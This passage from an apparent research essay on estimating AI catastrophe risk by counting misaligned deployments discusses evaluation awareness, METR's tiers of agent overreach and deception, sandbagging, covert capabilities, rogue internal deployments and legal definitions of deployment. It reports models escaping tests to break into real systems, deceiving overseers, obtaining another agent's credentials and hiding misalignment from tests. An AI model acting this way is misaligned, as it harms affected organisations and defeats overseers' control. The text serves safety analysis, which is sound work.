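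A model could misbehave far more often in real use than in tests. For example, a model might recognise 99% of traditional tests and mistake 5% of real conversations for tests, roughly as GPT-5.2 did in the OpenAI study. If it misbehaved 1% of the time when it did not think it was being tested, ten thousand traditional tests would produce about one case of misbehaviour, and a million real conversations would produce about 9,500. Tests could easily miss this misalignment, so it would count as context-dependent, but users would encounter it nearly as often as if it were pervasive.

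It is much less clear whether current models follow the pattern Mowshowitz describes, behaving well in tests and badly elsewhere. The misbehaviour that has worried people most doesn't fit this pattern, because it showed up in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In a separate case, the same model attacked a real software repository while stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took offensive actions.

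Newer models are harder to judge. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they behaved better in the institute's tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it treats a situation as a test in a way that affects its behaviour. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results showing that the tools found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even of whether it makes the model look better or worse.

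Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives this doubt some support. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of tests that had internet access, and so missed a fourth break-in from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The wider search is reassuring about this kind of incident, which leaves traces such as web addresses, but less so about sabotage that looks like ordinary work.

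The objection seems right about the categories, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's models have this kind of misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. It would be better to sort models by how often the triggering condition arises in real use. A model that misbehaves only when a question mentions fishing would then belong in a different group from one that misbehaves whenever there are no signs that it is being observed, even if the same tests missed both.

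### Overreach, deception and loss of control

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sorts incidents by what the AI agent did. Its collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries in mid-2026, all cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

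Both scores have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, ranks the incidents within each tier.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. METR also marks the incidents that came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, in which it runs without permission. The agents appeared to be far from able to make such a deployment survive a determined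 effort to shut it down.

These tiers resemble the nuclear rule more than Anthropic's three kinds of misalignment do. An agent that can defeat routine monitoring leaves people fewer chances to stop it, much as a leak past containment leaves one fewer barrier.

These counts don't measure how often incidents occur. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 successful cases of cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. A developer that publishes more will therefore have more entries. Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the 44 incidents, of which 13 involved Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Counting misaligned deployments instead of incidents would reduce those 21 to at most three, one for each model. Sorting deployments by severity would also require a choice between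 placing each model in the tier of its worst incident and placing it in the tier of its typical one. Using the worst would push heavily used models into higher tiers.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, grades outcomes rather than behaviour. It distinguishes three degrees by severity and persistence: deviation, the mildest; bounded loss of control; and strict loss of control, the most severe and lasting. Either misalignment or a plain malfunction can cause a loss of control.

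A company can't place a model on this scale when deploying it, because the outcome isn't known yet. The degrees are therefore more like release categories, which describe what escaped, than plant damage states. They could still help estimate *P*. If strict loss of control usually developed from bounded loss, an analyst could estimate the chance that a given kind of deployment leads to bounded loss, then multiply it by the chance that people fail to recover. For illustration, if each chance were 1 in 100, the chance of strict loss would be 1 in 10,000.

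### Three categories with invented numbers

Suppose analysts use three damage categories. Models in the mild category cheat on tasks to look successful. Those in the serious category get around access controls and hide it. Those in the extreme category persistently sabotage the people overseeing them. All the figures are invented:

| Category | Deployments per year | Chance of catastrophe for each | Catastrophes per year | Share of deployments | Share of risk |
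|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 90.7% | 3% |
| Serious | 0.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 32% |
| Extreme | 0.001 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.2% | 65% |
| Total | 0.551 | | 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% |

Nine-tenths of misaligned deployments fall in the mild category, which contributes almost none of the risk. About two-thirds of the risk comes from the very few deployments in the extreme category, much as it did from accidents that bypassed the containment at the Surry nuclear plant.

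A single total can therefore fall while the risk rises. Suppose developers halve the frequency of mild cases while that of extreme cases doubles. The total falls by 45%, from 0.551 to 0.302 a year, but the risk rises by 63%, to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. This could plausibly happen if developers trained away the misbehaviour that their tests detect while their models got better at concealing the rest.

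With only a single total, the nuclear industry's shortcut of assuming the worst case also greatly overstates the risk. Multiplying all 0.551 deployments a year by 10⁻², the chance of catastrophe in the extreme category, gives 5.5 × 10⁻³ catastrophes a year, more than 350 times the figure in the table. With separate categories, analysts could assume the worst case within each one and get a much tighter upper bound.

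The ranking depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of catastrophe for an extreme case were 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻², the serious category would contribute five times as much risk as the extreme one. The categories show which value of *P* is worth debating, though *P* remains uncertain.

### What the categories cost

Dividing the count leaves less data for each category, and most of the data would be about mild cases, which matter least. At the frequencies in the table, ten years of records would contain about five mild cases. There would be a 39% chance of seeing at least one serious case and a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one. If no extreme case turned up, the true frequency of such cases could still be as high as 0.3 a year at 95% confidence, 300 times the assumed value.

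Finer scales leave fewer incidents in each category. METR's two scores have four tiers each, which allows 16 combinations, so its 44 incidents average fewer than three per combination. That level of detail may be fine for describing incidents, but there are too few incidents to estimate how often each combination occurs. The data could probably support at most three or four categories for some time.

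Assessors already disagree about whether a model is misaligned at all, and they would also have to agree on how severe the misalignment is. Small error rates can matter a great deal when one category is much larger than another. If assessors wrongly placed one in 100 mild cases in the extreme category, they would record an extra 0.005 extreme cases a year, five times the true number, and the estimated total risk would roughly quadruple. Placing extreme cases in the mild category is just as easy and harder to notice, and a developer whose model is under review has a reason to argue for the milder category.

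Criteria based on acts instead of motives should help here too. Assessors could also divide their probability that a release is misaligned between the categories, instead of forcing each doubtful case into one. A release might get 4% for mild, 0.5% for serious and 0.01% for extreme. With the chances of catastrophe from the table, the 0.01% would account for about two-thirds of that release's risk. It would also be the hardest figure to check, because if it were correct, assessors would expect only one extreme case in 10,000 such releases.

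## Must the model also be capable of causing a catastrophe?

A small language model can be thoroughly misaligned but unable to do much damage. It would probably fail to break into a power company's computers, and it would have little opportunity to sabotage important research because nobody relies on its work. Counting its deployment adds one to *F*, the yearly number of misaligned deployments, but adds almost nothing to the chance of a catastrophe. Analysts could instead count only deployments of models that are both misaligned and capable of contributing to a catastrophe.

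The main reason to think AI systems were safe used to be that they were too weak to cause a catastrophe. MIRI (2024), the institute that Soares heads, told a US government consultation that the systems of the time probably posed no risk of catastrophe, primarily because they were not powerful enough. It added that many experts expected much more capable systems, to which this reason would no longer apply.

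A count of misaligned models alone would not show this change. Suppose that of 100 releases, 30 are misaligned, 20 are capable of contributing to a catastrophe, and 12 are both. Some years later, 30 of the latest 100 releases are misaligned and all 100 are capable. The count of misaligned models is still 30, but the number that are both misaligned and capable has risen from 12 to 30. An analyst who kept using the old value of *P*, the average chance that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe, would miss a 2.5-fold rise in risk.

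### Why multiplying the two probabilities can go wrong

An analyst who knows only that 30% of releases are misaligned and 20% are capable might multiply the two and conclude that 6% are both. That is correct only if capable models are misaligned as often as the rest. The general rule is

P(misaligned and capable) = P(capable) × P(misaligned, given capable)

If 60% of capable models are misaligned, the answer is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, twice the first estimate. These are the 12 models in the example above:

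| | Capable | Not capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Aligned | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The totals alone are compatible with anything from no models that are both to 20.

More capable models could be either more or less likely to be misaligned. They can find more ways to cheat their training, and misaligned models are more likely to get through testing if they recognise the tests. But developers probably work hardest on aligning their most capable models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* gives some evidence that misalignment increases with capability. Three Qwen models generally became more capable when allowed to reason before answering, and their scores for misaligned motives rose by 18% to 33%.

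So analysts would need to estimate the rate of misalignment among capable models directly, because the average rate across all models, most of them weak, could be very different.

### A second threshold to argue about

Requiring that a model be both misaligned and capable of causing a catastrophe leaves fewer events to learn from. If misaligned releases occur independently, the standard error rises from about 18% for a count of 30 to about 29% for a count of 12. Assessors would have to agree on capability as well as misalignment, and developers and outside evaluators already disagree about capability thresholds.

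Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, so the disagreement probably wasn't just due to a lack of access.

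The choice of test and cutoff can greatly affect which models are included. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results on how well its models could substitute for its researchers: 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for the internal Model 2. A 50% cutoff would include all three models, but a 60% cutoff would include only Model 2. Yet on a more general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress.

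Developers also revise their thresholds. The August report describes Anthropic's changes to its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. Mowshowitz expects that if any frontier lab's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. A count based on each developer's own thresholds would change with every revision.

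Misalignment can also distort the capability test. A misaligned model may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. If it sandbags well enough to look weak, the joint count leaves it out, even though it may be one of the most dangerous models. A count of misaligned models would still include it if assessors had other evidence of its misalignment.

### Carlsmith's combination

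The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a joint condition into his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The systems he worries about have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
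- **Strategic awareness:** their model of the world represents reasonably accurately what they could gain from having power over people and their surroundings.

Carlsmith treats misalignment as separate from these three properties, as a tendency to seek power in unintended ways because of problems with the system's objectives. A system with the three properties is dangerous if it also has this tendency, because it can see why power would be useful, plan how to get it and carry out the plan.

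He then estimates six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. By 2070, it becomes feasible to build such systems (65%), and there are strong incentives to do so (80%). Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (40%). Some of the misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%), this grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40%), and that is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%.

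Carlsmith can multiply his numbers because each is conditional on the steps before it. His 40% estimate for the difficulty of alignment applies to systems with all three properties, and he might have given a different figure for chatbots.

His chain has no step that matches a misaligned deployment, because the third probability is about how hard alignment is and the fourth already requires enormous damage. A takeover that relied on persuasion and economic pressure might not cause such damage before it succeeded. The three properties would also be hard to use as a rule for what counts. "Advanced capability" covers skills as different as hacking and persuasion, and a system that designed a dangerous pathogen on request could contribute to a catastrophe without much planning or awareness.

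### Motive, capability and evasion

The researchers behind the behavioural framework tried to measure a joint condition in existing models. They combined misaligned motive (*M*), capability to do harm (*C*) and the ability to evade monitoring (*E*), a similar split to the means, motive and opportunity in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They tested 13 models on 29 tasks covering 13 narrower traits, such as power-seeking, cyber capability and deception. Each factor is an average of trait scores between 0 and 1, and the overall score is

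loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

Because the score is the product of three factors, a model with no harmful capability scores zero, however bad its motives. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which the researchers consider too low for a loss of control. But the product of three fractions is smaller than any of them, so fairly high factors can produce a low score. A model with 0.55 on every factor would score about 0.17.

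The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour in 400 simulated cases, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful act and another model, GPT-4.1, didn't catch it. Across the 13 models, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. With so few models, the 95% range for this figure is wide, roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the 13 models also belong to the same family, Qwen. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

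This is encouraging for a first attempt, but some of the tests don't measure what their labels suggest. One component of misaligned motive is curiosity, and half of that score comes from how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which is usually good behaviour. In one scenario, the operator tells the agent to hide a copy of some attack code before deleting the original. A model that complies is following a bad instruction, so its compliance is weak evidence about its own aims.

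The score is also not a probability, so 0.12 doesn't mean a 12% chance of losing control. Multiplying averages doesn't account for links between particular traits. A model that excelled at cyberattacks but had no other dangerous skill would get a middling capability score, even though its motives might lead it to use that skill. The researchers acknowledge that multiplying the factors leaves their finer interactions unexplored.

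Requiring that the model be able to escape monitoring would also make qualifying deployments harder to count, because they would be the ones people are least likely to notice. They would be more dangerous on average, but the main attraction of this surrogate was that people might be able to observe it.

### When nearly every model passes

A capability condition changes the count of misaligned models only while some of them are too weak to meet it. It can't lower the count by more than the total number of weak models. If 30 of 100 released models are misaligned and 95 pass the capability test, at least 25 are both misaligned and capable. If 99 pass, at least 29 are both, so the condition barely changes the count.

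Frontier models have largely reached this point on some measures. In the behavioural framework, all 13 models scored between 0.58 and 0.74 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so a cutoff of 0.5 would exclude none of them. Scores for acting autonomously and for cyberattacks varied more, and Qwen3-14B, a small, older model, scored much lower than the others. Among the strongest models, capability explained little of the difference in behaviour. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attributed to a difference in evasion.

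Raising the cutoff would make the condition matter again. If a model had to be able to take over the world by itself, probably no current model would pass and the joint count would be zero. A cutoff between these extremes might work for a year or two before most frontier models passed it. Raising it again would then make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones, because a fall in the count might only mean that the test had become harder.

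It would be simpler to assess capability before misalignment. Each year, analysts could publish a list of models above a fixed capability level and count misaligned deployments only among those. In the earlier example, the list would have 20 models, 12 of them misaligned. The total is the same as under a joint condition, but the 60% rate covers only models capable enough to matter. A developer could still dispute whether its model belonged on the list, preferably before it knew whether the model was misaligned.

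Some weaker models would belong on the list because of how people use them. The pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic describes include poisoning the training data of future models, and a fairly weak model that writes a lot of training data could do that.

### Can current models hide what they are doing?

Anthropic's safety argument also depends on limits on what its models can do, but those limits have changed. Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the three claims behind this assessment: the models were unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals. In February 2026, Anthropic still claimed that its models had limited ability on long tasks.

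None of the eight main claims in the August report is about long tasks. The first claim is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control them. In April, Anthropic had similarly said that Mythos Preview's deception capabilities were not strong enough to invalidate the evidence about it.

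Many of the later claims depend on the first because they rely on a lack of visible misbehaviour as evidence of alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that tests would detect this 95% of the time if the model couldn't hide it. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the model could hide misalignment so well that the tests would detect it only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to 9.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the model can hide this well, a clean result leaves a risk of about 2.4%, most of which comes from the possibility that the model is hiding its misalignment. In this example, a modest doubt about covert capabilities roughly quadruples the estimated risk.

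According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at disguising their actions, acting only at selected moments, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and reasoning without writing it down. He thinks this is probably true for now but will become less true over time. His main objection is that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests and do badly on purpose. He accepts that evidence from models' internal activity is somewhat reassuring.

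Outside evidence on selective action is less comforting. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* showed that some frontier models can follow instructions to take an action only rarely. That falls well short of a model deciding for itself when to misbehave, but it is one of the skills a model would need to do so.

The behavioural framework gives Anthropic's claim some support. Models averaged 0.71 on recognising their situation, including whether they were being monitored, but only 0.18 on hiding their abilities and 0.21 on sabotaging the monitor. However, these scores mix ability with willingness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less willing to act against monitoring, and the researchers suspect that alignment training plays a major part in such differences. A low score could therefore mean that a model is unable to hide its abilities or sabotage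 the monitor, or that it is unwilling to. Unwillingness gives less protection than inability if a later model has worse motives.

Outsiders had little opportunity to check the argument in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

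A model's ability to hide misalignment is therefore a poor requirement for counting its deployment, but it greatly affects how far to trust the count. If assessors think a model might have this ability, they should assign it a higher probability of misalignment after clean tests than they otherwise would.

### Access and permissions

A model with administrator access to a hospital's computers can do more harm than the same model in a chat window. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues focus on such external conditions partly because people understand them better than a model's capabilities and tendencies. They consider the deployment context, the tools and resources available to the system, and its permissions to use them.

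They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them on their own. Society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong, because a loss of control still requires a catalyst, which could be misalignment or a malfunction. They expect society to reach this state eventually unless it manages the pressure to give AI more access, and they think some malfunctions would happen even if researchers solved alignment.

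This approach measures how often something goes wrong once capable systems have broad access, whereas a joint condition usually starts with a misaligned model and requires that it also be capable. Misaligned deployment could be one of the events counted. But a state of vulnerability describes society as a whole, and Stix and colleagues don't set a threshold for when it begins, so anyone counting only events within that state would have to decide when it started.

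*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the US government. An insider risk has two elements, authorised access and an action that can damage national security. The action can be deliberate or accidental, so it includes honest mistakes as well as misalignment. Human insiders have caused serious trouble with fairly ordinary skills. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, had legitimate access to the city's network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it.

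AI models increasingly have comparable access. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War runs them on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached over 1.3 million users. The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. Pistillo and colleagues don't show that these models are misaligned, and they warn that bad behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to real use. But this access makes a strict capability requirement seem less sensible, because a model with privileged access needs less skill to cause damage.

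Anthropic's policy takes the model's capability into account. *Autonomy Threat Models* summarises its first threat model as systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity" for goal-directed action and subterfuge.

Access is easier to check than capability or misalignment as a condition for counting, because organisations can usually look up which permissions they gave a model. But models can also gain access that the organisation didn't give them. In one of the behavioural framework's simulations, an agent without permission to open a database got another agent to share its credentials, then used them to copy the data. A rule based on permissions would have classed the first agent as low-access.

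An access condition would also exclude few widely used models. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a misaligned model, of which 990 give it only a chat window and ten give it administrator access to critical systems. The deployment meets the condition because of those ten. If the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸ for each chat window and 10⁻⁵ for each administrator account, the ten organisations account for about 91% of the risk.

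Access therefore seems more useful for estimating *P* than for deciding what to count. If nine of the ten organisations switched to a chat window, the model would still be one misaligned deployment that meets the access condition, but the risk from it would fall by about 82%. An analyst could see that fall only by recording how much access each organisation gave the model.

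## Does use inside the developer count as deployment?

Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not outsiders can use it. The developer often gives a model more access than any other organisation does. Its employees can connect a new model to the company's own code and servers before any customer can use it, and some models never reach customers. Counting internal deployment would add models that the public may never hear about to *F*, the yearly number of misaligned deployments.

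### Stages before public release

A model can affect people or computers outside its training software at several stages before release:

- **Training with tool access.** The model practises tasks in which it runs programs, edits files or browses web pages, usually in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment.
- **Evaluation.** Staff or invited specialists test it, often in simulated surroundings. In 2026 several models got out of such tests and broke into real systems.
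- **Contractor feedback.** Paid outsiders talk to the model and rate its answers, and the company trains on the ratings.
- **Staff pilots.** A few employees try it on real work.
- **Routine internal work.** Whole teams rely on it for coding, research or producing training data.
- **Selected outside testers.** Early customers or government institutes use it by agreement.

These stages can overlap or change order. Contractors may talk to a model that is still in training, for example.

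Some stages of internal use involve far more people than the term suggests. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They produced around 133 million exchanges with the company's bioweapon filters switched off. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse afterwards, but its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In April 2026 the company also learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was exposed in this way for about two weeks. Neither case is evidence of misalignment, because the fault lay with people and filters, but a misaligned model at this stage would have had contact with a large number of people.

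The start of the count depends on what deployment means:

| Deployment begins when | First stage counted |
|---|---|
| The model's actions can reach real systems | Training or evaluation, if the sandbox has a connection to the outside |
| People outside the company can talk to the model | Contractor feedback |
| Employees can use it for real work | Staff pilots |
| The company relies on it | Routine internal work |
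| Outsiders can use it for their own purposes | Early customers |
| Anyone can get it | Public release |

The definition in the top row is hard to apply because a company can be wrong about what its sandbox connects to. The date of public release is the easiest to determine, but that definition leaves out everything a company does with a model before release.

### The case for counting internal work

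In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them. Some may only ever be used there, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't use it. Their main worry about losing control is that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model for AI research. Such a model could gain access and resources without anyone noticing its goals.

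In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) add that the internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the public one. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal model change experimental code or launch training runs, which no public chatbot can do. Tests of the public version may therefore reveal little about the internal one.

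A model that helps build its successors can also affect *F* in later years. Suppose a misaligned model helps build four later models and raises each one's chance of being misaligned from 5% to 15%. It would add 0.4 to the expected number of misaligned deployments, on top of any harm it did itself. A count of releases would include only the successors and would not show that they had a common cause.

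This was mostly a forecast in April 2025, when Stix and colleagues noted that very little was publicly known about internal deployments. Anthropic's Model 2 now fits the forecast quite well. The company's staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which it described to Axios as one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates for internal purposes. The Next Web reports that Model 2 has not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

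Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models are severely misaligned across a broad range of inputs. But if Model 2, the most capable model in the company's August report, were misaligned in this way, a count of releases would never include it.

The same report mentions Model 1, which Mowshowitz describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely, even internally. Any rule that counts internal use as deployment therefore needs a threshold for how much use is enough.

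Internal use is safer in some ways. A company knows who its employees are and can switch a model off without upsetting customers, and a model with a few thousand users has fewer chances to manipulate people than one with a billion. These are good reasons to expect a lower *P*, the chance that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe, for harms that need a large audience. They apply much less to sabotaged safety research or poisoned training data, which require access that mostly exists inside the developer. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview lists a "persistent rogue internal deployment" as a pathway to harm, separate from a model copying itself out of the company.

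### METR's study of four developers

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided what non-public information the public report could include.

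METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent that is allowed to start jobs on a company's servers might launch extra copies of itself and give them work that nobody had asked for. METR sorted its evidence under three headings:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
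- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It predicted that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months. A similar exercise was tentatively planned for late 2026.

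A misaligned deployment begins when people decide to deploy a model, usually without knowing that it is misaligned, whereas agents start a rogue deployment themselves. A rogue deployment is one thing that could go wrong after a misaligned deployment, so its likelihood belongs in *P*. METR's conclusion therefore supports counting internal use, because it suggests that *P* is not negligible there. But "plausibly" gives no estimate of how often a rogue deployment would happen.

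METR assessed companies over a period of time and designed the exercise to be repeated on a schedule rather than at each release. This suits models without a release date, such as Model 2. Four companies assessed for one month amount to a third of a developer-year of exposure.

The pilot was not designed to hold companies to account. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore much better evidence of a problem in the industry than of which developer has the biggest one.

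### Legal definitions of deployment

Lawmakers have also had to decide when their rules begin to apply to a model, and the EU's AI Act uses two events. A company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use for its intended purpose, which Kwon and Casper point out includes supply "for own use". If employees in the EU used Model 2 in a coding tool, Anthropic might have put an AI system into service without placing it on the market.

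However, the Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models, such as Claude, only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper answer this with Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights, but it also says that models with systemic risk, the most powerful class, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't bind the courts.

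The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. The first covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that this exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The second covers systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think a model used to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for this scientific exemption. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identifies four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment, but finds the objection based on the scientific exemption especially complex.

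California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so contractor feedback and most outside testing would not count. The law covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from it, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state confidential summaries every quarter.

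New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions and also makes large developers register with the state. Neither law defines "extensively". It could mean ten engineers who use a model all day, or a thousand who each use it once a week. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, instead defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would therefore not apply to Model 2 while Anthropic kept it in-house.

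Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU and found that "deploy" could usually be read more broadly than public or commercial release. An analyst who counts internal use as deployment would therefore have some legal support, but would still have to set their own threshold.

### The EU inquiries

The break-ins of summer 2026 caused a practical dispute over the wording of the AI Act. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

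In October the European Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said publicly only that it was still assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

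The companies' best defence is probably the exemption for testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both him and an anonymous Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

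The Commission had earlier taken a broader position, telling the journalist Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The two positions are consistent only if the duties apply during testing but the Commission doesn't enforce them until something gets out. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. He attributes the difficulty to the Act being product legislation built around entry to the market.

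The official's test may suit enforcement, but it would be a poor rule for counting misaligned deployments. It depends on an outcome, so if two equally misaligned models went through the same evaluation and only one escaped, only that one would count. The test would also leave out a model that quietly sabotaged its developer's research but never accessed another company's computers.

### Counting every training run

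Starting the count at training would be more cautious, since a model with tools could in principle do harm there, but it would make *F* too large to be very informative. Developers train many experimental models and delete most of them. Models often pick up bad habits that later training removes, and safety researchers make some models misaligned on purpose to study them. A company that doubled its number of small experiments could double its *F* without making anyone less safe.

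If deployment were defined as starting at training, a misaligned candidate would also count before tests could stop it. Better tests then could not lower *F*, only *P*, which nobody knows how to estimate.

This argument also applies to internal use. If a company lets its staff rely on a model before testing it for misalignment, the tests come too late to prevent that deployment. I think *F* should reflect this, both because the staff are exposed to an untested model and because it would give companies a reason to test earlier. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend specific tests for scheming before internal use begins.

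The reply is weaker when a training run or test is connected to real systems. What the model does there is much closer to real use, even if the company didn't intend it. It seems better to record these escapes as a separate kind of event than to count every run as deployment because a few might escape.

### How nuclear analysts treat shutdown

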